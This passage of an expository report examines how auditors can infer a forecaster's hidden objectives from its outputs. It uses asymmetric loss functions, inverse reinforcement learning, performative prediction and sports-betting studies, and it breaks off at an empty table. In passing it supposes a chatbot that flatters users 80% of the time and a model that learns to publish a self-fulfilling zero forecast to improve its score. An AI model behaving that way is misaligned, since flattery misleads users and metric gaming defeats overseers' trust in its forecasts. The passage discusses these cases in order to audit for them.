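An auditor could apply the same method to a point spread by treating it as a forecast of the favourite's winning margin. Levitt's shading bookmaker, whose favourites cover 48% of the time, would appear to treat understating that margin as 1.08 times as bad as overstating it. A typical sample would need about 2,400 games for a gap this small to reach the usual threshold of statistical significance.

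### Irrational forecasters and unequal costs

Before this work, economists usually tested forecasters by assuming that their loss rose with the square of the error, equally for forecasts that were too high or too low. A rational forecaster would then publish the mean, and its errors would average zero and be unrelated to anything it knew when forecasting. Studies of professional forecasters often found that their forecasts failed these tests, and many concluded that the forecasters were irrational.

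Elliott and colleagues showed that unequal costs can produce the same failures. If costs rise with the square of the error but have different weights in the two directions, a rational forecaster's average error is

average error = (1 − 2α) × average absolute error

with errors measured as the outcome minus the forecast. If α is 0.4 and the average absolute error is two percentage points, outcomes will exceed forecasts by 0.4 points on average. The standard test treats this as a mistake. The opposite problem can also arise, because a forecaster's biased information may cancel out the effect of its unequal costs. According to their calculations, a bias as large as 3.5 standard errors could go almost undetected if the costs were unequal enough.

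They then examined 108 participants in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, each of whom had predicted growth in US output for at least 20 quarters. Ninety had underestimated growth on average. When the tests assumed equal losses from overestimates and underestimates, between 19 and 56 of the forecasters failed at the 5% level, depending on the instruments. When the tests allowed unequal losses, the failure rate fell to around 5% for most sets of instruments, about what chance would produce among rational forecasters. Most estimates of α were between 0.3 and 0.5. At 0.4, the loss from overestimating growth is 1.5 times the loss from underestimating it, so a moderate inequality was enough to explain the bias.

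But passing the more flexible test is not strong evidence of rationality, because the test estimates an extra parameter from only a few dozen forecasts and, as the economists acknowledge, probably has little power to detect misused information. They found more direct evidence about objectives in a different survey, which recorded where forecasters worked. At the 10% level, they rejected the joint hypothesis that the forecaster was rational and treated over- and underprediction as equally bad for six of 15 forecasters in banking, one of 12 in industry and none of six in universities. An academic probably has less reason than a bank's economist to prefer errors in one direction, but the samples are too small to show that incentives caused the difference.

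### Many loss functions produce the same forecast

Suppose an auditor somehow knows that a forecaster is rational and has good information. The forecasts still don't determine its loss function. Consider a forecaster that publishes the median, and let the cost of forecasting x when the outcome is y be ½|xᵇ − yᵇ|, for positive numbers. Whatever the value of b, the median is the best forecast, because raising every number to the same positive power leaves their order unchanged. But the costs of particular errors are very different. When the outcome is 1:

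| Value of b | Cost of forecasting 0 | Cost of forecasting 2 | More costly error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.21 | Too low, by a factor of 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Neither |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.50 | Too high, by a factor of 3 |

In *Unrestricted and controlled identification of loss functions*, Lieli, Stinchcombe and Grolmusz (2019) applied a broader version of this family to the IMF's budget forecasts for France from 1980 to 2000. They estimated α at 0.45 with b = 1, as in the original study, and at 0.33 with b = 3. Both estimates had a standard error of 0.11, and neither differed significantly from 0.5 at the 5% level. They also found that the same forecasts were compatible with loss functions skewed in either direction, and they conclude that the α in the original study is informative about the shape of the loss function only if the loss depends solely on the forecast error. That may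 not be true of budgets, where missing by one percentage point could matter more when the deficit is already large.

The same problem affects forecasters that publish the mean. Schmidt, Katzfuss and Gneiting (2019), in *Interpretation of point forecasts with unknown directive*, note that any smooth, strictly convex function φ gives a loss function, φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x), for which the mean is the best forecast. Squared error is the case φ(t) = t². They therefore recommend that auditors estimate which summary of its beliefs the forecaster reports, such as the mean, a quantile or an expectile, instead of the loss function. An expectile is a version of the mean that weights outcomes above and below it differently. Some data cannot distinguish even these summaries. If the forecaster's beliefs always follow a normal distribution, for example, its 0.40 quantile is also its 0.35 expectile.

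They tested this approach on the US Federal Reserve's forecasts of economic growth from 1969 to 2012. Forecasts made late in the previous quarter were consistent with a constant quantile of 0.59, slightly above the median. For forecasts made around the middle of that quarter, a quantile that rose with predicted growth fitted well, but a constant quantile fitted poorly. By their estimates, the Fed published roughly its 0.46 quantile when it predicted no growth and its 0.63 quantile when it predicted 4% growth.

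Six years of daily rainfall forecasts for London by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts showed a similar pattern. A forecast of 1 mm corresponded to about the 0.42 expectile, and a forecast of 10 mm to about the 0.70 expectile. The centre's supercomputer model produces these forecasts, but experts tune it and may have preferred settings that gave plenty of warning of heavy rain.

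These results don't establish that either institution exaggerated on purpose. Suppose a forecaster aims at the median but adds random noise or overreacts to news. Its highest forecasts will usually be too high and its lowest too low, so the estimated quantile will rise with the forecast. Schmidt and colleagues warn that a poor forecast can pass as optimal if the test allows enough flexibility in what the forecaster reports.

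In their simulations, the result also depended heavily on the choice of instruments. With 250 observations, one test rejected a false account of the forecaster's behaviour 97% of the time when the instruments included the forecast. When they replaced the forecast with an older outcome, the rejection rate fell to 10%, which is how often the test would reject a true account.

Machine learning adds another complication, because developers often train a model with one loss function and evaluate it with another. *Orthogonal inference for machine learning forecasts* (Quaini, 2026) gives the example of models that predict investment returns, which developers may train with a loss function that reduces the influence of extreme errors and then judge by squared error. They may also add a penalty for complexity, which pulls predictions away from the best fit to the training data. An auditor could mistake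 the resulting bias for a sign of a hidden objective when it comes from an ordinary technique for making forecasts more reliable.

### How much variation would be enough

More varied data can considerably narrow the set of possible objectives. In *On the Recoverability of Forecasters' Preferences*, Lieli and Stinchcombe (2012) prove that an auditor who knows the full probability distribution behind every forecast can recover almost all continuous loss functions, up to a change of units, if those distributions vary enough. The exceptions include the proportional losses that economists often assume. The theorem requires enormous variation, including changes in which outcomes are possible, so it is mainly useful for showing which kinds of data would help.

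Restricting a forecaster's choices can reveal more about its loss function. Suppose two forecasters hold the same beliefs about a yes-or-no event, but one has squared-error loss and the other has the loss produced by φ(t) = t³. Both report the probability they believe, so their forecasts are identical. If an auditor lets them answer only "yes" or "no", the first says yes when the probability is above 50%, but the second says yes only when it is above 67%, because its loss from a false alarm is twice its loss from a miss. Lieli and colleagues show that such restrictions can separate loss functions that share the mean as their best forecast, but not those that share a quantile.

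Yes-or-no forecasts can be informative about a forecaster's objective even if the auditor doesn't know the forecaster's beliefs. A rational forecaster says yes when the probability reaches a cutoff c, equal to the loss from a false alarm divided by the sum of the losses from a false alarm and a miss. Suppose that, of the people who describe a certain symptom to a chatbot, it tells half to see a doctor, and 10% of the whole group are seriously ill. Even if the chatbot caught every serious case, only 20% of the people it referred would be seriously ill. If its probabilities are accurate, its cutoff can't be higher than 0.2, so it treats a missed illness as at least four times as bad as an unnecessary referral.

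Lieli and Stinchcombe show that if the event happens with frequency p and the forecaster says yes with frequency Q, then c lies between (p − Q)/(1 − Q) and p/Q. An auditor can tighten these bounds by calculating them separately for different groups of cases. Even precise bounds won't distinguish a developer's concern for patients from its fear of lawsuits.

### Inferring goals from behaviour

Computer scientists study a more general version of this problem, called inverse reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to act to collect as much reward as possible. The inverse problem is to watch a person or system act and work out what reward it was pursuing. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that this is closely related to economists' separate work on how people make decisions over time. Researchers in both fields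 found that several reward functions could explain the same behaviour.

In one common model, a system chooses each action with a probability that depends on its total expected reward, including future reward. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that these probabilities depend only on the differences in total expected reward between the available actions. If a chatbot gives a flattering answer 80% of the time and a frank one 20% of the time, and neither answer affects future reward, the model implies that flattery earns log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 more units of reward than frankness. The data can't determine whether the two rewards are 1.39 and 0 or 101.39 and 100.

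When actions have later consequences, a reward can also be moved from one time to another. For example, one recommender system might earn 10 points when a visitor subscribes. A second might earn 4 points when a visitor becomes engaged, lose them if the visitor's interest fades or the visitor leaves, and earn 6 more if an engaged visitor subscribes. Both systems earn a total of 10 points from a visitor who subscribes and none from one who leaves, so they should make the same recommendations, even though only the second system's reward depends on engagement.

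Researchers call this change potential shaping. It adds the expected value of some function Φ at the next state and subtracts its value at the current one, with the usual discount for delay:

new reward = old reward + γ × E[Φ(next state)] − Φ(current state)

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, in the common model, these are essentially the only changes to a reward that leave behaviour the same, apart from changes to the reward in situations that never arise. The proof takes the starting conditions and the environment's response to each action as fixed. In 2023, Joar Skalse and co-authors compared several kinds of data, including demonstrations and judgements about which of two sequences of actions is better, and worked out which rewards each kind leaves indistinguishable.

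This ambiguity is harmless for some purposes. Rawat and Rust describe a project that used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate what drivers care about, such as time, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16–24%. The system could recommend good routes using any reward function that led to good choices, even if it wasn't the only possible description of what drivers want.

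Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, identify a more serious problem. Behaviour depends on both a reward and a planner, their term for the process that turns a reward into actions. If an auditor assumes nothing about the planner, any reward is compatible with any behaviour. The trade association might forecast high because it wants to avoid low forecasts and plans competently, or because it wants to forecast the median but its planner is biased. It might even want its forecasts to be as wrong as possible but reliably do the opposite of what it intends.

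Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an auditor can't exclude the last explanation, absurd as it sounds, by preferring simple explanations. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds very little to the length of a program that describes them. A program that describes the system's goal as doing whatever it does is shorter still, and probably shorter than a realistic account of its goals and biases. Their argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which any chosen explanation is the shortest, and computer scientists have no agreed definition of "reasonable".

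They conclude that inferring goals requires assumptions that can't come from the behaviour itself. They point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, which suggests that people share such assumptions. An auditor could assume that a bookmaker's skill at forecasting doesn't depend on which teams are popular. If the bookmaker prices games between obscure teams accurately but repeatedly overprices popular teams, incompetence becomes a less plausible explanation. The equivalent test for a language model is to ask it the same question with and without a hint about the answer the user wants, as in the controlled experiments described later.

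### Assumptions that make objectives recoverable

| Assumption | What an auditor could then recover | How the assumption could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The forecaster makes good use of the information in the instruments | The mean, quantile or expectile it reports, if its beliefs vary enough in shape | Its information is biased in a way that resembles unequal costs |
| In addition, costs depend only on the error and have a known form, such as proportional | The relative cost of forecasts that are too high and too low | The same error matters more at some levels than at others |
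| The auditor knows the forecaster's beliefs, which vary very widely | Almost any continuous loss function, up to a change of units | Outsiders rarely see those beliefs |
| The system chooses according to a known model, and the auditor knows the reward for one action in every situation | The rewards for all other actions | The reference reward is only a convention |
| Skill is the same whether or not the forecaster has a reason to distort | Whether its errors follow its incentives | Popular teams or sensitive questions are harder to predict |

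The reference reward needs care. Econometricians often set the reward for one action, such as doing nothing, to zero. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents such normalisation as a way to select one reward from the many that fit. The normalisation makes estimation possible, but an auditor who reported that a system "gets no reward" from doing nothing would only be restating the assumption. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) selects a reward by preferring simple structures, such as one that rarely changes over time or one that combines only a few features. This is useful if the developer is known to have written a simple reward, but there is less reason to expect simplicity in a reward learned from millions of user ratings.

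### Predictions that change their own outcomes

All of these methods also assume that publishing a forecast doesn't affect the outcome. This is nearly true of a point spread, which rarely changes how players play. But a warning about a bank can lead its customers to withdraw their money, and a recommender system puts the videos it predicts a user will watch at the top of the screen, which makes the user more likely to watch them. Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this problem performative prediction in 2020.

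Suppose an agency publishes the probability that a bank will suffer a run within a year. If the figure is below 50%, depositors ignore it and 10% of banks have a run. If it is above 50%, depositors take fright and 90% of banks have a run. The agency can publish 10% for every bank or 90% for every bank. Both policies are perfectly calibrated and have the same expected Brier score, 0.09. An agency that earns money from alarming headlines would choose 90%, and one that feared blame for causing a run would choose 10%. An auditor who saw only the forecasts and outcomes would find both equally accurate.

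An accuracy objective can also lead to poor calibration. Suppose the chance of a run is 0.2 + 0.5q, where q is the published probability. The only calibrated forecast is 40%, since publishing it leads to a run 40% of the time. But the expected Brier score is 0.2 + 0.1q, which is lowest when the agency publishes zero. Runs then happen 20% of the time despite the forecast of zero, but the expected score improves from 0.24 to 0.20 because the outcome has become easier to predict.

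Perdomo and colleagues call the 40% forecast performatively stable, because a model retrained on the data it produced would keep making the same forecast. They call the forecast of zero performatively optimal, because it has the lowest error after people have reacted. Two developers could both truthfully say they had trained for accuracy and still get different forecasts. If one repeatedly retrained a model on recent outcomes, its forecasts would approach 40%. If the other rewarded a model for its score after publication, and the model could explore different forecasts, it could learn to publish zero.

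An auditor could learn more by having the agency withhold its forecasts for a random selection of banks. If the agency gave every bank a 90% chance of a run, but only 10% of those with unpublished forecasts had one, publication must have caused most of the runs at the other banks. To find out whether the agency wanted that effect, the auditor would still need to know what the agency expected depositors to do and how it benefited.

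## Evidence from prices and results alone

Betting odds hardly affect the games they predict, so an auditor with enough results can check whether some kinds of bet win more or less often than their prices imply. Explaining any difference is harder, because several objectives, or ordinary mistakes, can produce it.

### Favourites in the National Football League

Levitt tabulated how often favourites covered the spread in 21 seasons of the National Football League (NFL), from 1980 to 2001.

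| Type of game | Games | Favourite covered |
|---|---|---|
| Home team favoured | 3,310 | 48.8% |
| Visiting team favoured | 1,483 | 46.7% |
| All games | 4,793 | 48.2% |

Favourites covered at least half the time in only four of the 21 seasons. If each season had an even chance of reaching that mark, four or fewer would do so only about 0.4% of the time. The size of the spread made little difference. Favourites by three points or fewer covered 47.8% of the time, and favourites by more than six points covered 48.5%.

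Someone who had bet against every visiting favourite would have won 53.3% of the time, just above the 52.4% needed to break even, and made about 1.8% on the money staked. But the margin of error on that winning rate is about 2.5 percentage points, so the true rate could easily have been too low to make money. The gap between home and visiting favourites could also be due to chance.

Levitt explains this record by shading, but balancing could also explain it, since both strategies raise the spread when the public prefers favourites. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each percentage point off a favourite's chance of covering moves 2.5% of the money to the underdog. A balancing bookmaker would give visiting favourites a 46.7% chance of covering if an accurate spread would have drawn about 58% of the money to them. A shading bookmaker would choose the same spread if that share would have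 been 66.5%. The auditor would see identical spreads and scores in both cases, although the balancing bookmaker would have half the money on the visiting favourite and an expected profit of 5%, while the shading bookmaker would have 58% of the money on it and an expected profit of 6.1%.

Levitt's argument about the limits of shading doesn't settle the question either. A bookmaker that wanted to keep underdog bettors from profiting would not let favourites' chances fall below 47.6%. The observed 46.7% is lower, as balancing would allow, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

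Bookmakers might also have overrated visiting favourites by mistake. Spreads and scores can't rule this out, but an uncorrected mistake seems less likely than a commercial decision, because bookmakers had two decades to notice the pattern and economists published evidence of it in the 1990s.

### Popular teams

If bookmakers respond to their customers' tastes, prices should be most distorted when one team has many more fans than the other. Economists without betting data have estimated popularity from attendance, votes for players and social media, and have found distortions in opposite directions.

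The American evidence mostly points to worse prices for fans. Avery and Chevalier (1999), in *Identifying Investor Sentiment from Price Paths*, found that bets on NFL teams they classed as glamorous lost unusually large amounts. They had expected this because they assumed that bookmakers balance their books, so that fans' money would push up the price of a famous team. Forrest and Simmons (2008), in *Sentiment in the betting market on Spanish football*, accept the finding but question the explanation, because industry sources had told them that Las Vegas bookmakers don't try to balance the betting on each game.

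Feddersen, Humphreys and Soebbing (2018), in *Sentiment Bias in National Basketball Association Betting*, examined more than 32,000 professional basketball games from 1981 to 2012. They measured each team's popularity by how full its arena had been and by fans' votes for the annual all-star game. Spreads made popular home teams bigger favourites than their winning records alone would predict, which raised the price of betting on them. The economists conclude that bookmakers shaded spreads to increase their profits.

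The betting results don't support that conclusion well. If bookmakers had shaded against popular home teams, those teams should have covered the spread less than half the time. Home teams with one of the largest advantages in attendance covered in 51.9% of 1,235 games. Popular teams may have been better than their winning records suggested, in which case the larger spreads were accurate.

In another study, the same economists counted teams' Facebook "Likes" in seven European and North American leagues. Feddersen, Soebbing and Humphreys (2013) reported in the working paper, *Sentiment Bias and Asset Prices*, that bookmakers offered "favorable betting lines for popular teams", although bets on those teams were no more likely to win. In the published version, they wrote that bookmakers raised the price of betting on such teams. Because a "favourable" line can favour either the team or the bettor,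 an auditor who compares studies of this kind should check how often the bets won.

In Spain, Forrest and Simmons found better odds on the better-supported team. They analysed 1,510 top-division matches from 2001 to 2005, using one online bookmaker's odds and the difference between the two clubs' average home crowds in the previous season. A team whose average crowd had exceeded its opponent's by 10,000 was about 2.1 percentage points more likely to win than a team at the same odds with no such advantage. In 907 Scottish matches, with another bookmaker's odds, the figure was 4.9 points. Franck, Verbeek and Nüesch also found better odds on popular clubs in England, especially at weekends, when more casual bettors may take part.

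These effects hold the odds fixed, so they don't mean that every fan got a bargain. In the Spanish data, a ten-point rise in the probability implied by the odds came with a rise of only about 6.5 points in the chance of winning, other things equal. Favourites were therefore relatively poor value, and popular clubs were usually favourites, so the two effects partly cancelled out. In a simple test on the following season, betting on every club with a crowd advantage above 20,000 still lost only 2.3% of stakes, compared with about 16% for random betting, though this rule produced only 70 bets.

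Forrest and Simmons think the bookmakers did this deliberately, because earlier research had found odds at least as accurate as the best statistical model of football then available. But a bookmaker can be accurate overall and still misjudge one factor. Forrest and Simmons acknowledge that odds-setters may have paid too little attention to a big club's ability to recover from poor form. Random errors in the odds would also produce similar estimates, because a statistical model gives less weight to a noisy measure of a team's chances and more to anything else that predicts winning, such as crowd size or home advantage. But random errors alone would not explain why bets on big clubs typically lost so little in each of the earlier seasons too.

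In *Against All Odds?*, Braun and Kvasnicka found that, within a single competition, some bookmakers offered worse prices on their own national team and others offered better ones. They collected odds from one bookmaker in each of 12 countries on 218 qualifying games for the 2008 European football championship. They compared each bookmaker's probability of a win for its own national team with the probabilities implied by odds in countries not involved in the game. The table shows the seven countries with a statistically significant difference, plus the Netherlands. A positive number means a worse price for home fans.

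| Bookmaker's country | Own team at home (percentage points) | Own team away (percentage points) | Owner | Excess of implied probabilities over 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria | +5.1 | +3.5 | State | 20.7% |
| Denmark | +4.8 | +4.0 | State | 14.6% |
| Italy | +2.0 | −0.1 (not significant) | Private | 11.2% |
| Spain | +1.6 (not significant) | +3.8 | Private | 10.1% |
| Slovenia | −1.9 | −0.4 (not significant) | State | 14.9% |
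| Netherlands | −1.9 (not significant) | +1.3 (not significant) | State | 24.6% |
| France | −2.4 | +0.1 (not significant) | State | 22.8% |
| Sweden | −3.8 | −3.7 | State | 25.0% |

This method uses foreign bookmakers' odds, rather than results, as a proxy for the true probability, so four or five games per country were enough to estimate each difference with a standard error of about one percentage point. An auditor relying on results would need roughly 2,500 games for the same precision. However, the comparison measures disagreement between bookmakers, and the foreign odds could be the inaccurate ones.

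Braun and Kvasnicka attribute the better prices to loyal fans who would bet on their own team or not at all, and the worse prices to loyalty, overconfidence or both. The theory is hard to refute because it can explain both better and worse prices. All three bookmakers with significantly better prices for home fans were also state-run, and a state lottery company may have aims other than profit.

Some of the differences may come from how the economists removed the commission, which they divided in proportion to the prices. If bookmakers with large commissions put more of the commission on outsiders, this method makes their favourites look less likely to win than other bookmakers' odds suggest. The Swedish, Dutch and French bookmakers had the three largest commissions, and all three appeared to underrate their own teams at home, where those teams were probably often favourites.

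### The favourite-longshot bias

In many betting markets, bettors lose more on average on outsiders than on favourites, a pattern called the favourite-longshot bias. An auditor can detect it by grouping bets by their odds and comparing the average return in each group. At least three causes could produce it. The bookmaker may be protecting itself against insiders, as in Shin's model, or reducing the risk of a large payout, as in Whelan's. Bettors may also enjoy long odds or overestimate small chances, which lets the bookmaker charge them more for bets on outsiders. The first two causes are forms of exposure management, while the third is a response to the audience.

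The bias can arise without a bookmaker. Levitt notes that economists have often found it in pool betting on horse races, where the bets themselves determine the odds and the operator takes a fixed share whichever horse wins. An auditor who assumed that someone had chosen those odds would be looking for an objective that didn't exist.

Some markets have the opposite bias. Forrest and Simmons found that favourites were worse value than outsiders in Spain, and other economists reported the same in American baseball and ice hockey. Forrest and Simmons warn that studies of American sports may have mistaken a popularity effect for one related to the odds. Strong teams tend to have more fans, so if bookmakers charge fans extra, bets on favourites will lose more even when bettors don't care whether the odds are long or short.

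Point spreads reduce this confusion because they give both teams a nearly even chance of covering. If a bookmaker's spreads are biased against popular teams, the reason is unlikely to be a taste for long odds or protection against large payouts.

### An NFL bias that disappeared

Bookmakers also take bets on whether the two teams' combined score will be over or under a published total. In NFL games from 1979 to 2000, the economists Rodney Paul and Andrew Weinbach found that when this total was 47.5 or more, the under won 58.7% of the time. They thought that bettors liked to bet on high scores and that bookmakers set the highest totals too high in response.

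Kelly and Chen, in *Bettor biases and market efficiency in the NFL totals market*, tested the same rule on the next 18 seasons. From 2001 to 2009, the under won 141 of 236 such bets, or 59.7%. Paul and Weinbach had chosen the rule before these games were played, so it was probably more than a lucky pattern in old data. But from 2010 to 2018, the under won 218 of 463, or 47.1%. Because scoring had increased, Kelly and Chen also tried a cutoff of 51.5 for the later seasons, and the under still won only 48.5%.

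Bettors' habits hardly changed between the 2004–2009 and 2010–2018 seasons. In both periods, at least 56% of bets were on the over in three-quarters of games. Each extra point in the published total raised the over's share by about 0.8 percentage points in the earlier seasons and about 1.0 in the later ones. Kelly and Chen conclude that bookmakers had stopped exploiting bettors' preference for the over and moved towards unbiased forecasts, probably because of competition and better-informed bettors.

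But a bookmaker trying to balance its book could have made the same change. The data show the number of bets, not the dollars staked, and a few large bets on the under could offset many small ones on the over. If well-informed bettors had begun staking more on the under, such a bookmaker would have lowered its totals even though most customers still bet on the over. Kelly and Chen acknowledge this limitation but note that the shares of bets and dollars were highly correlated in earlier data.

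The profits from betting on home underdogs also seem to have faded. Earlier studies had found the strategy profitable, but Humphreys, Paul and Weinbach reached different results for the 2005 to 2011 seasons in *Bettor Biases and the ‘Home-Underdog’ Bias in the NFL*, even though bettors still preferred visiting favourites.

Competition alone can remove a bias, even if the bookmaker's objective stays the same. Whelan and Hegarty (2026), in *Market Structure and Prices in Online Betting Markets*, conclude that bookmakers set prices much as economists expect any profit-maximising firm to, offering better value to more price-sensitive customers.

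Auditors can look for remaining biases by comparing odds with a statistical model as well as with results. *Fear of the Draw, Consumption and Mistaken Heuristics* (2026) does this for the English Premier League. A model gives a separate probability for every match, so the auditor doesn't have to wait for thousands of results. However, any gap between the odds and the model could be due to an error in the model.

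### Movements between opening and closing prices

Prices that change before a game give an auditor another forecast to compare. Suppose many favourites open at 3 points and close at 5. If they win by about 5 on average, the bets or news that moved the spread contained real information. If they win by about 3, the opening spread was right and the movement made it worse. Across all games, the auditor can estimate k in

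winning margin − opening spread = k × (closing spread − opening spread) + chance

where k is 1 if the whole movement was justified and 0 if none of it was. A bookmaker with an accuracy objective should have a k near 1, because it would ignore bets that told it nothing. If k is well below 1, either something other than accuracy moved the price or the bookmaker overestimated what its customers knew. But a k near 1 is also consistent with balancing if the best-informed bettors stake the most.

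*Racial Biases and Market Outcomes* (Igan, Pinheiro and Smith, 2014) reports that John Gandar and co-authors found in 1998 that bettors moved spreads in a direction that made them more accurate. This suggests that bookmakers were learning from bets, but a bookmaker that only wanted to balance its book would have gained the same accuracy.

Avery and Chevalier found that NFL spreads moved predictably during the week, partly in response to facts that were public before betting opened. They linked this to bettors who followed supposed experts, put too much faith in winning streaks and overbet well-known teams. A bookmaker aiming for accuracy would have included those facts in its opening spread, and so would one aiming to balance its bets, if it could predict them. The movement therefore suggests that bookmakers adjusted to money as it arrived, although a bookmaker that shaded its prices might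 also move its spreads if its customers changed during the week, for example if more fans bet at the weekend.

Igan and colleagues used opening spreads to test whether bettors or bookmakers were responsible for a racial bias in basketball betting. From 1993 to 2008, teams with more black players faced larger spreads and beat the spread less often. In a second set of games, from 2003 to 2010, the change from opening to closing spread was not robustly related to the teams' racial composition. Bookmakers had apparently included the bias from the start, and Igan and colleagues think they wanted to profit from bettors' stereotypes. But the opening spread would look the same if bookmakers were trying to prevent unbalanced bets, or if the people who set it shared the stereotype.

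Such tests also need prices that move. Levitt found that NFL spreads changed an average of 1.4 times in the five days before a game, usually by half a point. In 90% of games, Tuesday's spread was within a point of the spread at kickoff. In the European football betting that Forrest and Simmons studied, odds usually appeared about three days before a match and then stayed the same.

### Objectives that leave no trace in prices

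Prices can be unbiased even when the book is very unbalanced. In the football matches that Flepp and colleagues studied, more than 80% of the money in an average match was on three or more goals, yet neither side of the bet had systematically better returns. An auditor with only odds and scores could not have told these bookmakers from ones whose customers were evenly divided, or known that these bookmakers stood to lose money whenever a match was high-scoring.

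Averages can also hide biases in individual prices. Braun and Kvasnicka found differences for national teams playing at home that ranged from +5.1 to −3.8 percentage points across 12 countries but averaged only 0.2. An auditor who pooled the countries would probably have found no bias, even though some bookmakers were charging their home fans more and others were charging them less. To avoid this, the auditor has to decide in advance which bookmakers or games to analyse separately, which requires some idea of what the bookmakers' customers want.

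## Evidence from prices combined with the bets placed

Data on bets can help distinguish a bookmaker who balances the money from one who shades the line, because a shading bookmaker should have more than half the money on the popular side of a point spread. Levitt was one of the first economists to use such data. Even the newer figures mostly show how bets split between the two sides, not how many dollars customers staked.

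### Levitt's contest picks

Levitt used 19,770 picks on 242 games from a contest that an online bookmaker ran during the 2001–02 NFL season. Each of the 285 entrants paid $250 and picked five games a week against the spread for up to 17 weeks. The bookmaker returned all the entry fees as prizes, with 60% going to the entrant who made the most correct picks.

The picks were far from balanced. The more popular team had between 50% and 55% of the picks in only a fifth of games. If entrants had chosen by tossing coins, this would have happened in nearly two-thirds of games. The more popular team had almost two-thirds of the picks in the median game, and more than 80% in nearly a tenth of games.

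The imbalances in betting were easy to predict. They would have been hard to predict if the bookmaker had wanted balance but couldn't guess which team the public would like. Favourites attracted 60.6% of all picks, and 68.2% when they were the visiting team. In more than 90% of games with a visiting favourite, the visitor was the more popular choice. The bookmaker could have moved closer to balance by giving visiting favourites larger spreads.

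| Type of pick | Number of picks | Share of picks in games of that kind | Picks that won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home favourite | 6,741 | 56.1% | 49.1% |
| Visiting underdog | 5,270 | 43.9% | 50.4% |
| Visiting favourite | 4,904 | 68.2% | 47.8% |
| Home underdog | 2,286 | 31.8% | 57.7% |

The more popular the type of pick, the less often it won, as one would expect from shading. But this is weaker evidence than it looks, because the favourite's figures in each kind of game nearly determine the underdog's, so luck alone would produce this ordering about one time in eight.

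Levitt then estimated what a bookmaker would earn from bets split the same way. He weighted each type's chance of winning by its share of the picks, which gave bettors an overall win rate of 49.45%. A bookmaker that collects $110 on each losing bet and pays $100 on each winning one would make 0.5055 × 110 − 0.4945 × 100 = 6.16% per bet. That is an estimated 23% more than the 5% it would make with a balanced book.

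### Problems with the 23% estimate

The entrants won 50.1% of their picks, not 49.45%. A bookmaker that had taken the picks as equal bets would have made about 4.8%, slightly less than from a balanced book. The 49.45% figure assumes that, within each type of game, a team's popularity had nothing to do with whether it covered the spread. In this season the more popular picks did a little better than that assumption implies, though Levitt couldn't establish whether the entrants knew something or were lucky.

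Neither win rate differs significantly from 50%. Everyone who picked the same team won or lost together, so the 19,770 picks contain only 242 independent results. Levitt estimates that if a bookmaker had 63% of the money on one side of every game, the standard deviation of its profit over a season would be 2.5 percentage points. Recalculating from the same assumptions gives about 1.7 points. The estimated gain of 1.16 points is smaller than either figure, and a bookmaker would need between nine and 18 seasons for a gain of that size to become statistically significant. The contest therefore shows what entrants preferred, but the evidence that prices were unfair to people who bet that way comes from the 1980–2001 record.

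Contest picks may also differ from actual bets. Paul and Weinbach, in *Does Sportsbook.com Set Pointspreads to Maximize Profits?*, objected that entrants paid once for the whole season and risked no extra money on each game. Many regular bettors stake more than the $250 entry fee in a week. Levitt acknowledges that gamblers with large bankrolls, who weren't in the sample, might have been betting heavily on the other side.

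The contest fixed its spreads on Tuesday but accepted picks until Friday, which probably made the picks more lopsided than real bets. If a quarterback was injured on Wednesday, for example, entrants could all pick the opponent at an outdated spread. However, Levitt found similar results after dropping games in which the real spread moved substantially. The prizes probably had the opposite effect, because an entrant who copied the crowd was unlikely to finish far ahead of it and so had a reason to choose unpopular teams.

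Levitt also looked for entrants who could consistently beat the spread, since a bookmaker with unbalanced books would be vulnerable to them. Success early in the season didn't predict success later, and the distribution of wins resembled that of coin tosses. But entrants had skipped about 18% of their possible picks, and Levitt filled these in with simulated coin tosses, which made the distribution test less likely to detect skill.

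### Tickets and money

Later researchers obtained figures from real bookmakers. Some give each side's share of the money, while others give its share of the tickets, or individual bets. Suppose 80 people each bet $50 on a favourite and 20 people each bet $200 on the underdog. The favourite has 80% of the tickets, but each side has $4,000, so the book is balanced. An auditor who saw only the tickets would wrongly conclude that the bookmaker was taking a large risk.

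Even exact shares of the money may not show the bookmaker's final position. The bookmaker might have passed some bets on to another bookmaker, and it will usually have taken bets at several spreads during the week. The figures combine these bets even though a favourite that wins by four covers a spread of three but not a spread of five.

### Betting on the NFL from 2005 to 2008

Sportsbook.com, a large online bookmaker, published the percentage of money on each side of its bets. Paul and Weinbach collected these figures for all 256 regular-season NFL games in 2006–07. They estimated that a home favourite of three points attracted about 56% of the money and one of seven points about 61%. The estimates for visiting favourites were 72% and 78%. Bets on the total score were also lopsided, with about 63% of the money on the over at an average total.

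That season, the underdog covered the spread in 66 of the 103 games (64%) in which at least 70% of the money was on the favourite. Paul and Weinbach concluded that Sportsbook.com was setting its spreads to maximise profit, as Levitt's model assumes.

A win rate of 64% is hard to explain as a deliberate policy. Anyone could see the published percentages and bet on the same underdogs, and a bettor needs to win only 52.4% of the time to make money. Paul and Weinbach suggest that the bookmaker was protected from such bettors because it could limit stakes and refuse bets. These limits would allow some extra shading, but luck probably accounts for much of the result. Paul and Weinbach mention that betting on home underdogs lost heavily in the previous season.

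Humphreys used data from four online bookmakers, including Sportsbook.com, for the 2005 to 2008 seasons. The data gave each team's share of the number of bets, which Humphreys treated as its share of the money because anecdotal evidence suggested the two were similar. Favourites attracted an average of 60% to 62% of bets in each season. In about nine games out of ten, the split was too uneven to guarantee the bookmaker a profit.

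To estimate the bookmakers' returns, Humphreys assumed that customers bet the same total amount on every game. Humphreys ran one simulation with all the bets at the opening spread and another with all of them at the closing spread. A balanced book would have returned 5% in both.

| Season | Favourites that covered | Simulated return at opening spreads | Simulated return at closing spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
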